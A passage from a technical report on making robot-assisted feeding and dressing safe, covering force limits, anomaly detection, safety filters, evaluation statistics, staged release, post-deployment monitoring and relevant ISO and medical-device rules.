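One way to prevent injury is to make the arm yield when the person pushes against it. Shaikewitz and colleagues' controller subtracts a multiple of the measured force from the robot's own push, so the fork gives way when the person presses on it. The fork yields easily in every direction as it enters the mouth, but resists more along the line of withdrawal as it leaves, because otherwise the person's bite would hold it in place.

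The robot switches when it detects a bite, which it defines as an upward or downward force above 0.3 newtons. It withdraws if it detects no bite within 1.5 seconds. A person whose jaw closes slowly could lose the food, and a push of the tongue could register as a bite. The robot also locates the mouth only once, so the person has to keep still for the next 10 seconds. Shaikewitz and colleagues consider this reasonable for many people who have difficulty moving their heads, but it isn't reasonable for someone with spasms.

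Force limits also need a working sensor. On the Washington robot, a separate program checks 60 times a second that the sensor and the emergency stop are connected, and the arm stops if it receives no confirmation from that program for half a second. At 10 cm per second, the fork could travel 5 cm in that time.

### Detecting an abnormal attempt

Some faults show up in a combination of signals before any one of them crosses a limit. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, trained a neural network to recognise normal feeding, so that anything else would stand out. It works like this:

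1. Twenty times a second, the program reads 17 signals: sound, three components of force on the utensil, the torque at seven joints, and the positions of the spoon and mouth.
2. The network compresses the recent signals into three numbers, $z_t$, and reconstructs from them the range of signals to expect.
3. The program calculates how unlikely the actual signals $x_t$ are, given that range. Unfamiliar patterns get high scores because the network has practised only on normal attempts.
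4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the usual score at that stage of the movement, $\hat f(z_t)$, by more than a margin $c$:

$$-\log p(x_t) > \hat f(z_t) + c$$

Park and colleagues tested the detector on 352 attempts with eight people. Of these attempts, 160 included staged faults of 12 types, such as a collision, a hidden face or a mouth out of reach. They trained the detector on seven people and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each person. It scored 0.871, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.808 for the best alternative using the same signals.

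A detector with that score might catch 80 percent of abnormal attempts and raise false alarms in 20 percent of normal ones. If 20 bites in 1,000 go wrong, it would catch 16 of them and interrupt 196 normal bites.

Unfamiliar people would probably make this worse. All 24 people who supplied data for the study were able-bodied and aged 19 to 35, and Park and colleagues told them not to move their upper bodies. Someone who trembles or leans forward could therefore set off the alarm repeatedly during a normal meal. A larger $c$ would make the alarms rarer but also let more real faults go undetected.

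A wrong goal can look normal. If the camera places the mouth too high, the spoon moves smoothly to the measured position, and the signals stay consistent with one another until the spoon touches the face. In a deliberate collision that Park and colleagues graphed, the alarm came as the force began to build up. An alarm at that point can limit an injury but doesn't prevent the contact.

A 2024 system by Jenamani and colleagues also identifies the kind of contact. From a tenth of a second of camera and force data, it distinguishes an accidental bump outside the mouth, a tongue guiding the utensil, a spasm and a bite. It yields to a tongue or a spasm but withdraws the utensil after a bite, so if it mistook a spasm for a bite, it would pull when it should yield. The 3,072 training examples came from six people without mobility limitations who acted out each kind of contact. The complete system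 then fed 13 care recipients, who stressed its comfort and safety. This is encouraging, but a successful meal doesn't show how often the system misclassified a contact or whether any real spasms occurred.

A robot can also improve its timing before it makes contact. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to estimate when a person is ready for a bite. The researchers trained it with 14 people without motor impairments and report that it also performed well on a different robot with two people who have them. Two people are too few to cover the ways swallowing and head movement can differ.

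### A filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter checks each movement that a policy proposes and changes it just enough to satisfy a set of rules. E2-CARE, a 2026 system by Wu and colleagues, uses two kinds of rule. Hard constraints, such as a minimum distance from people, are fixed in advance and must always hold. A language model writes soft constraints to suit the situation, such as keeping the arm out of the person's view of the television. The filter can relax a soft constraint, with a penalty, when it can't satisfy every rule.

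For a distance rule, let $h$ be the distance between robot and person minus the minimum distance. The filter then requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the margin may shrink. Suppose the minimum is 0.10 m, a value from the paper's example of a robot with a knife, and $\alpha(h)$ is $h$ per second. At a distance of 0.16 m, $h$ is 0.06 m, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.06 m/s. At 0.12 m it may move at 0.02 m/s, and at 0.10 m it may not approach at all.

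If this distance rule applied to the spoon, the spoon would never reach the mouth. The designer has to relax the rule for the spoon but can keep it for the rest of the arm, since each constraint specifies the part of the robot it covers. For contact such as a bite, Wu and colleagues switch to a yielding controller and an emergency stop that triggers above a set force. Protection at the mouth, where the spoon can do most harm, therefore depends on the force limits rather than the distance rule.

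Contact is difficult for filters in general. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain that the physics changes abruptly when a tool touches a surface, so a single smooth rule often fails at that point. They recommend limiting how fast a force rises and how long it lasts, as well as its size.

The filter also depends on knowing where the head is. In *Feel the Bite*, two earlier methods misplaced the mouth by 8.3 and 11 cm on average when a utensil hid part of the face, compared with 0.4 cm for the new method. The test used images of only two people, with the utensil added artificially. If the program places the whole head 8.3 cm too far back, a 10 cm rule leaves a real gap of 1.7 cm. With an error of 11 cm, the spoon touches the face while the filter still calculates a safe distance. The policy and the filter may well use the same camera, in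 which case one error would both misdirect the spoon and shift the protected zone, but it wouldn't affect a force sensor.

Even when the measurements are perfect, a person's movement can bring them too close to the robot, because the paper's formula for $dh/dt$ includes only the robot's own motion. Once the gap falls below 10 cm, the robot in the example retreats at a speed proportional to the shortfall, which is 4 cm per second at a distance of 6 cm. A head that kept coming at 10 cm per second would close almost the whole gap. With $\alpha(h) = 5h$, the gap would settle at 8 cm, but the robot could approach at 0.30 m/s from 16 cm away.

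Wu and colleagues tested E2-CARE in 130 simulated homes. The table shows the share of time the robot satisfied every constraint, hard and soft.

| Scenario | E2-CARE | E2-CARE with exact positions | Fixed safety rules only | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, watching television | 96% | 100% | 42% | 35% |
| Feeding, in company | 90% | 95% | 42% | 36% |
| Bathing in a bathtub chair | 75% | 83% | 55% | 34% |
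| Bathing in bed | 66% | 74% | 44% | 42% |

The figures combine both kinds of constraint, so a breach may mean only that the arm blocked the television. Wu and colleagues also report that the robot completed around 95 percent of attempts without a collision. Bed bathing scored poorly even with exact positions, so better cameras alone wouldn't fix it. The tests didn't include drinking or dressing.

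Five people aged 20 to 26 took part in each scenario of the user study. For feeding in company, they rated the robot significantly safer and more appropriate with the constraints than without them. Those ratings measure how safe people felt, and five people are too few to reveal a rare failure. Wu and colleagues say the guarantee holds only if perception is accurate.

### When stopping is not safe

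Most of these safeguards stop the robot. That works when a spoon is on its way to the face, but a tilted cup would keep pouring, so the robot has to level it before stopping. A utensil inside the mouth has to yield during a spasm, since a rigid one could injure the person.

It is harder to choose a safe response when a sleeve snags. Suppose the fabric has caught on a stiff elbow and is pulling on it with 10 newtons. If the gripper freezes, the fabric stays taut, and the force rises if the arm jerks or sinks. Moving the gripper back a little should slacken the sleeve, but moving it too far could drag the cuff over a bent thumb. Opening the gripper stops the robot from pulling, but someone who can't move the arm may be left stuck in a twisted sleeve, and a weak arm that was resting on the fabric may drop. The safest response is probably to slacken the fabric by a few centimetres, hold it loosely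 and call a caregiver.

A robot that asks for help may not get an answer. Users of the Washington robot can pause or redirect it at any time and have an emergency button within reach. But the list of possible problems that a care recipient helped write includes network failure, failure of the device that runs the app, and noise that stops voice control from working. A person who is choking can't answer a question either. The robot therefore needs a safe action for when no answer comes, such as withdrawing the spoon or levelling the cup.

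The robot also has to recognise when to ask for help. The CoinRun agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin, and a feeding robot with a wrong goal could likewise reach the person's face before its uncertainty rises. A request that depends only on the policy's own uncertainty is therefore a poor last safeguard, and the person or a caregiver needs a way to interrupt the robot without waiting to be asked.

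## What should an evaluation measure before and after deployment?

Before a robot feeds or dresses someone without a researcher in the room, its developers need to know how often it fails, with whom and how badly. Most studies so far don't provide this information because they tested robots with a few cooperative people, or with simulated people much like those used in training.

### Name the intended users

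A test plan starts with a written description of the people the robot is for. "People who need help with eating" is too vague to test. A usable description gives ranges, such as mouth heights from 90 to 135 cm, and specifies the minimum neck movement a person needs, the strongest tremor they can have and how they can tell the robot to stop. It also lists who the robot is not yet for, perhaps people with sudden spasms.

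The participants in an evaluation should match the people the robot is meant for. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly half of user studies in this field include nobody with the disabilities in question. Travelling to a laboratory can mean booking a caregiver and a vehicle and rearranging meals and medicines. One of the three projects the paper describes instead took its robot arm to a rehabilitation trade fair and tested it with 24 people in four days. Another worked for weeks in one man's home. The trade fair covered a broad range of impairments but allowed only a short session with each person, while the home study allowed more time but covered only one person's impairments, so a developer needs both.

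Each person should also take part on more than one day, because a single session on a good morning would miss daily changes in ability. Nanavati and colleagues learned from a long-term partner that the strength of a person's voice can vary daily, which affects voice control. In a survey reported in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), two participants said their physical limitations varied from day to day.

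### Vary one feature, then several

Size, movement and preferences can each cause a failure, so a test should change them separately before combining them. In a simulator, a developer can start with a person like those in training and add a taller body, a stronger tremor or a slower preferred speed. Testing every combination takes eight conditions. Four of them might give these invented results:

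| Simulated person | Success |
|---|---|
| As in training | 95% |
| Taller | 90% |
| Stronger tremor | 85% |
| Taller, with a stronger tremor | 55% |

If the losses added up, the last row would be 80 percent. The further 25-point drop comes from the combination, perhaps because the arm is almost fully stretched at the new height and can't follow the swinging head.

In other kinds of robot work, several changes at once have sharply reduced performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes a benchmark in which single disturbances cut success by a third to a half, and all of them together cut it by more than three quarters. In another benchmark, the policy that did best under familiar conditions did not do best under combined changes.

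Researchers cannot assign a tremor to a real participant the way they can in simulation. They can only record each person's size, movement and preferences and check which combinations they have covered. They can use the simulated results to decide which combinations to look for when recruiting.

The plan should also include changes in lighting, cameras and computer hardware. Wibowo and colleagues classified a selection of robustness studies and found none that tested a change in sensing or in how the policy runs on its hardware. They recommend that any robustness claim state exactly which changes the test covered.

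### Hold out whole people and whole impairments

Splitting recorded bites at random into training and test sets would put bites from the same person in both, so the policy could do well on the test because it had learned that person's habits. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, warns that repeated measurements of one person share information. All of a test participant's data should therefore stay out of training. This applies to every trained part of the robot, including the face detector, the force model and the threshold for raising an alarm.

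Holding out a whole type of impairment from training is a harder test. A developer could train a policy on simulated people with weakness or limited movement, test it on simulated people with tremor, and then repeat this, holding out each of the other two types in turn. The results give some idea of how the robot would cope with an impairment that nobody anticipated. They underestimate how well a product trained on all three types would perform, so such a product also needs a test with new people of every type.

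If developers keep adjusting a policy until it does well with the test group, they have in effect trained it on that group. They should therefore keep another group of people out of all development until the final test.

### What to record

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three researchers who watched a robot pour ice into a sink, then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the attempt a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends that the designer of the behaviour write detailed criteria beforehand and that someone else score the attempts. For feeding, a criterion could be that the food is in the person's mouth, nobody helped, and the force stayed below the limit.

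| Measure | What to record for each group of users |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | Attempts that meet the written criterion, and the stage at which the others failed |
| Force | The highest force in each attempt, where on the body it acted, and for how long |
| Spills | How much, where it landed, and any coughing |
| Discomfort | The person's own rating, given in a way they can manage, and any refusal to continue |
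| Interventions | Every act of help by the user, a caregiver or a researcher, with the reason |
| Aborted attempts | Every stop by the robot, the person or a safeguard, with the cause |

A robot's success rate has to include aborted attempts in the total. If a robot attempts 100 bites, delivers 70, misses 10 and aborts 20, its success rate is 70 percent. Leaving out the aborted attempts would raise the rate to 87.5 percent, and a robot that aborted whenever a person trembled could still score highly.

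Average force can hide the one contact that matters. Ninety-nine bites at 0.5 newtons and one at 12 newtons average about 0.6 newtons.

Recording the stage at which each attempt fails helps the developer find the cause. One of the policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested served a pancake in 4 of 23 attempts, yet it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Similarly, a dressing robot that always gets the sleeve to the elbow has a different problem from one that misses the hand.

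They also recommend signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements over time. A rule for feeding could be

$$\Box\big(\text{distance to face} < 10\ \text{cm} \;\rightarrow\; \text{speed} < 5\ \text{cm/s}\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". A program can check the rule automatically and calculate how close the robot came to breaking it. If the robot's top speed near the face was 4 cm per second, it had a margin of 1 cm per second.

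A robot that never approaches the face can't break this rule. In the researchers' bowl-pushing example, the attempts with the largest margins were those in which the robot never touched the bowl. Safety scores should therefore be reported alongside success rates. A success rate alone isn't enough either. Two successful attempts by one bowl-pushing policy scored −2.72 and −11.13 on a smoothness scale, where lower means jerkier, but a success rate would count them equally.

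### How an average hides a group

Suppose a robot succeeds in 98 percent of attempts with nine-tenths of its users and 50 percent with the rest. The overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 93.2\%.$$

This average hides the smaller group's low rate, and it also depends on where the robot works:

| Share of users in the smaller group | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10% | 93.2% |
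| 40% | 78.8% |

If developers publish the rate for each group, a care home can calculate the average for its own residents.

Recruiting in proportion to the population leaves the smallest group with the least certain result. With 200 trials, the smaller group would get 20. If 10 of them succeed, the Wilson interval, a standard formula that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends, gives the range of plausible success rates:

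$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials, $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. The interval is 30 to 70 percent, even if every trial is independent. It makes sense to overrepresent the smaller groups when recruiting and to correct for this when calculating the average.

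Developers should name only a few groups before the test. If they compare twenty groups afterward, they can expect about one to stand out by chance.

### Searching for natural movements that cause failure

Even a varied set of test people may not include anyone whose movements make a policy fail. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) introduced RIGID, a method that searches for such movements in simulation. It trains new simulated people to lower the robot's reward while still moving naturally. The movements must be natural because a person who flails wildly can make most policies fail but may not resemble any real user.

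The researchers tested RIGID on the scratching task in Assistive Gym, with the itch at one of two points on the arm. They first trained a simulated person and a robot together and kept that person as a reference. They then trained a robot policy to help the reference person, which it did with nearly 100 percent success. The search worked as follows:

1. The researchers recorded 40 attempts with the reference person, about ten minutes of movement in all.
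2. They trained a new simulated person, $\pi'_H$, to maximise

$$-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H),$$

   where $R$ is the reward that the robot's policy $\pi_R$ earns with this person, $D$ is the difference between the new person's movements and those of the reference person $\pi_H$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that difference.

3. To estimate $D$, they trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell the new person's movements from the recordings.
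4. They repeated the training with values of $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10. With a tiny $\lambda$ the new person does whatever harms the robot's performance most, and with a large one they move almost like the reference person. Naturalness often jumped suddenly between two values, so the program tried more values in the largest gap.
5. They plotted each new person as a point. The horizontal axis is naturalness, the share of movements that the discriminator mistook for the reference person's. The vertical axis is how badly the robot did, from 0 to 1.

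The outermost points form the natural-adversarial frontier. The search found nobody who was both more natural and worse for the robot than any given person on it. Computing one frontier took 54 training runs and 648 processor-core hours.

The area under the line measures a policy's robustness in one number, and a smaller area means a more robust policy. However, very different policies can have the same area. Suppose one policy loses half its performance at every level of naturalness, while another fails completely below a naturalness of 0.5 and works perfectly above it. Both have an area of 0.5, but most people would be better off with the second. He and colleagues advise plotting the whole line as well.

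The policy that had almost never failed with the reference person turned out to have many failures with people whose naturalness was between 0.4 and 0.8. The researchers then compared four ways of training:

| Training | Area (lower is better) | Success with natural movement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with one simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| With three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which estimates the person from their movements | 0.668 | 95% |
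| Standard, then further training on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

The paper describes both existing methods as more robust than standard training, but by these figures PALM was slightly less robust. The difference may not mean much, because standard policies that differed only in their random seed also had different frontiers. The last method did best on both measures, but the design favored it somewhat, because the extra people it trained on came from RIGID and its score came from the same kind of search.

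Real people also tried two of the standard policies in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used the simulated robot normally, and one researcher tried to get hit by it. At any given level of naturalness, RIGID had found movements at least as bad for the robot as anything these nine people did. The researcher found the policy with the larger area easier to break, since just extending an arm sent the robot into an unstable rotation. In a separate study, 15 newcomers compared movements from RIGID with movements from real users that had similar naturalness scores, and saw no large difference in how closely the two resembled the reference.

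This is good evidence that the search finds failures people would miss. The evidence that the area predicts failures in use is weaker because it comes from only two policies and eight ordinary users.

The main limitation for care recipients is that these experiments defined "natural" as similar to one simulated person. A real spasm would count as unnatural, so a failure caused by one would appear at the far left of the graph, where a developer might dismiss it. The method also accepts recordings of real people, so a developer could record people with tremor, spasms or weak necks and plot a separate frontier for each group.

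The discriminator scored one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect an unnatural sequence of ordinary poses. A search using a different measure of naturalness also found some failures that the discriminator-based search had missed, so a single frontier doesn't include every danger. A frontier also doesn't show how often real people will make the harmful movements, which only repeated trials can estimate.

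### How many trials are enough?

If a robot completes 100 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. At that rate, the chance of 100 successes in a row is 5 percent, which is the usual limit for 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 2.95\%$$

Someone who takes 60 bites a day would experience nearly two failures a day at that rate. This may be acceptable if the robot drops a pea, but not if it pokes the person in the eye with a fork. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

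Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty about a robot's true success rate. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could have a true rate as low as 83.2 percent. This calculation uses a slightly stricter convention than the one above.

These formulas assume independent trials, and 30 trials with one person are not independent. If the robot can't reach a person's mouth at breakfast, it probably can't at lunch. The usual correction divides the number of trials by a quantity called the design effect:

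$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same person. It is 0 if knowing one result says nothing about that person's other results, and 1 if they are all the same. The 2023 dressing study with 510 trials had 30 from each of 17 people. Its effective size depends on $\rho$, which is an assumption here:

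| Correlation within a person | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 510 |
| 0.1 | 131 |
| 0.6 | 28 |
| 1 | 17 |

A feeding robot that always aims at the average mouth would be close to the last row.

Extra trials with the same people soon add little information. If the correlation between trials with the same person is 0.1, even an unlimited number of trials with 17 people would give no more information than 170 independent trials. Spreading the same 510 trials over 51 people would give as much information as 268 independent trials.

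*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to tests of language models and cautions that it is only an approximation. The correlation is also rarely known in advance. *Model validation in machine learning* therefore recommends treating the number of people as the main sample size when estimating how a system will do with someone new. By that reasoning, if 17 people all finish a test without an injury, up to 16 percent of future users could still be injured in a test of the same length.

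Trials can also depend on each other because each bite changes what is left on the plate for the next one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has the same problem with consecutive jobs. It recommends treating a whole run, which for feeding would be a meal, as one observation, or allowing for the dependence in the analysis. It also notes that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable with few runs, so a study of six meals could not safely rely on them.

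### Comparing two policies

Evaluations in robotics commonly run ten trials per policy, which is enough to detect only very large differences. For a success rate near 50 percent, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty at about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points. Telling a policy with a 60 percent success rate from one with a 70 percent rate takes about 356 independent trials of each, according to *Physical AI*.

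Testing both policies with the same people reduces the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points, assuming their results differ in 30 percent of pairs. For a feeding robot, a pair would be one person taking a bite from each policy in the same position. Ideally, each pair would come from a different person.

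Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies within one session without telling the scorer which policy is running. Hiding this matters even more in care, because a participant who knows which policy is new may rate it more kindly or lean further towards the spoon.

Sequential tests can save many trials by letting researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them from yes-or-no results to graded scores, such as how far up the arm a sleeve got. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports savings of about 45 percent, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports up to 70 percent. However, the evidence is only strong enough for the question the test was designed to answer. If a test stops after 18 trials because the new policy clearly gets sleeves further up the arm, those trials provide almost no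 evidence about rare injuries.

Evaluators can run thousands of simulated trials, but the results can overstate or understate real-world success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for certifying a success rate.

This guidance comes from robots that handle objects, not people, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* has not yet tested its protocol. It recommends using 93 different objects to estimate success with unfamiliar objects to within 10 points, because extra trials with the same object add little. If people vary as much as objects do, a claim about unfamiliar care recipients would need about 93 of them, far more than took part in any of the feeding or dressing trials. Until someone runs a study of that size, a developer can honestly report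 only a wide range for the success rate.

### Release in stages

No test before release can rule out rare injuries, so it makes sense to increase the robot's freedom gradually. One possible sequence is:

1. Simulated people held out from training, along with a search like RIGID's.
2. A manikin with force sensors, including staged spasms, snags, power cuts and lost sensor connections.
3. Volunteers who can pull away from the robot and stop it themselves.
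4. Care recipients from every intended group, with a trained person holding a stop button.
5. Meals or dressing at home with a caregiver in the room.
6. Use at home with a caregiver within call.

Nanavati and colleagues describe cafeterias and offices as a stepping stone between the laboratory and people's homes. Testing there would fit between the fourth and fifth stages. Tests with volunteers at the third stage can reveal faults, but they don't count as evidence about the intended users. The groups can move through the stages at different speeds. A robot could reach the sixth stage with people who have steady heads while remaining at the fourth with people who have spasms.

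The developers should set the conditions for each step before seeing the results, and count people as well as bites. Ten home users who each take 60 bites a day produce 3,000 bites in five days. If nobody is hurt, the formula for independent trials gives an injury rate below one in a thousand bites. But with only ten people in the sample, as many as 26 percent of users could still get hurt in their first five days.

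### Watch for changes in the person

After deployment, a rise in the robot's failures can be an early sign that the person has changed. Suppose a robot normally misses 5 percent of bites, meals have 20 bites, and an alarm goes off after four or more misses in one meal. If misses are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 63 meals, or every three weeks at three meals a day. If the person's condition worsens and the miss rate rises to 20 percent, the alarm has a 59 percent chance of going off at each meal and should take about two meals on average. If the miss rate rises only to 10 percent, the chance is 13 percent and the alarm would take seven or eight meals on average. Smaller or slower changes could go unnoticed for longer, so the developer also needs to compare miss rates across weeks or months.

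The number of misses can stay steady even as eating with the robot takes more effort. A person whose neck is getting weaker may strain further forward for each bite, or a caregiver may begin to nudge the spoon. The log should record how far the person moves, how often someone steps in and how long each bite takes. It should also include skipped meals, since a person who dislikes the robot may stop using it.

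Monitoring the camera's readings isn't enough either. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70 percent of the time and its camera is accurate. After a change, it starts on the left only 30 percent of the time, but the camera image is mirrored, so 70 percent of the readings are still "left". Similarly, if a care recipient began to lean the other way and a technician refitted the camera the wrong way round in the same week, the readings would look normal while the spoon went to the wrong side.

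After a change, Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate drop in performance separately from the recovery. For example, deliveries might fall from 95 to 70 percent when a person gets a new wheelchair, then rise to 90 percent three days later after a therapist adjusts the settings. That is a 25-point drop, a three-day recovery and a remaining loss of 5 points. These measures don't require knowing the cause. The initial drop may matter most to the care recipient, because those three days include about nine meals.

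Some changes should trigger a new assessment even if the log looks normal. A stroke, a new swallowing problem, a new chair or a change of medication can alter what counts as a safe bite. For someone with a progressive disease, a therapist could repeat the assessment at fixed intervals.

### Retest after every update

An update to any trained part can change where the spoon goes, and so can a new utensil, a different camera or a faster chip. Some changes are outside the developer's control, for example when a robot depends on a language model that another company runs and revises.

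A fixed set of test conditions makes such problems visible. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the unchanged policy failed all eight attempts from the same arrangements. If its true success rate had still been 65 percent, eight failures in eight attempts would happen about once in 4,400 such tests.

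Eight attempts were enough to detect the failure because the policy had broken down completely. Eight attempts, or a quick retest in someone's home, would probably not be enough to detect a drop from 95 to 85 percent. A sensible routine after any change would be a short check with a manikin, then tests with the full set of simulated people, then supervised meals with a few users from each group before the update reaches everyone. The developer should keep the old version available so users can go back to it.

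### Decide in advance when to withdraw

Deciding whether to withdraw a robot is easier if the criteria were written before release, because after an incident the company has strong reasons to explain it away and users may have come to rely on the robot. Suppose a company has promised no more than one hard contact with the face in 10,000 bites. If the promise held, two or more such contacts would occur in 2,000 bites less than 2 percent of the time, so two would be good grounds for withdrawal. At least one would occur about 18 percent of the time, so a single contact is weak evidence against the promise. But if that contact injured someone, the company should stop the function everywhere until it understands the cause, whatever the statistics.

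Withdrawal can be limited to certain people or functions. If the failures occur only with people who have tremor, the robot can stop feeding that group, and if they occur only inside the mouth, it can go back to stopping in front of the lips. The function should return only after a new test with the people for whom it failed.

Taking the robot away also has a downside, because a man who has learned to eat with it while his caregiver does the laundry suddenly loses that independence. Before release, each user needs an arrangement for who will feed or dress them if the robot has to stop.

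### What the standards cover

The rules for a care robot depend largely on what its maker sells it for. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the international safety standard for industrial robots, excludes healthcare robots, service robots and aids for people with physical impairments. Certification under that standard therefore does not show that a robot arm can safely feed a person.

The closest match is ISO 13482, which covers robots that provide personal or professional services and whose current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, ISO listed the final draft of a second edition as in the approval phase. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots but excludes robots that are medical devices. It covers a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them is within its scope.

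The 2024 draft is organised by hazard, such as collisions, physical contact, mental stress and the robot's autonomous decisions. For most hazards it has separate clauses on safe design, protective measures, information for users, and verification and validation. These clauses would prompt a manufacturer to check that a robot's force limit works, but the manufacturer would still have to decide which care recipients to test it with.

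Under the draft, the required reliability of a safety function depends on how severe an injury could be, how likely the hazard is and whether the person can avoid it. Someone who can't turn away from a spoon has little chance of avoiding the hazard, so the same robot's force limit should need to be more reliable for that person than for someone who can lean back.

A robot sold to help people with paralysis eat would probably count as a medical device in the European Union, where the Medical Device Regulation includes products intended to compensate for a disability. The regulation requires a clinical evaluation before sale and continued surveillance afterwards. United States law also depends on the product's intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration's requirements increase with the risk. The same arm could therefore fall under ISO 13482 if sold to fetch drinks, and under medical-device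 law if sold to hold the cup to a patient's lips.
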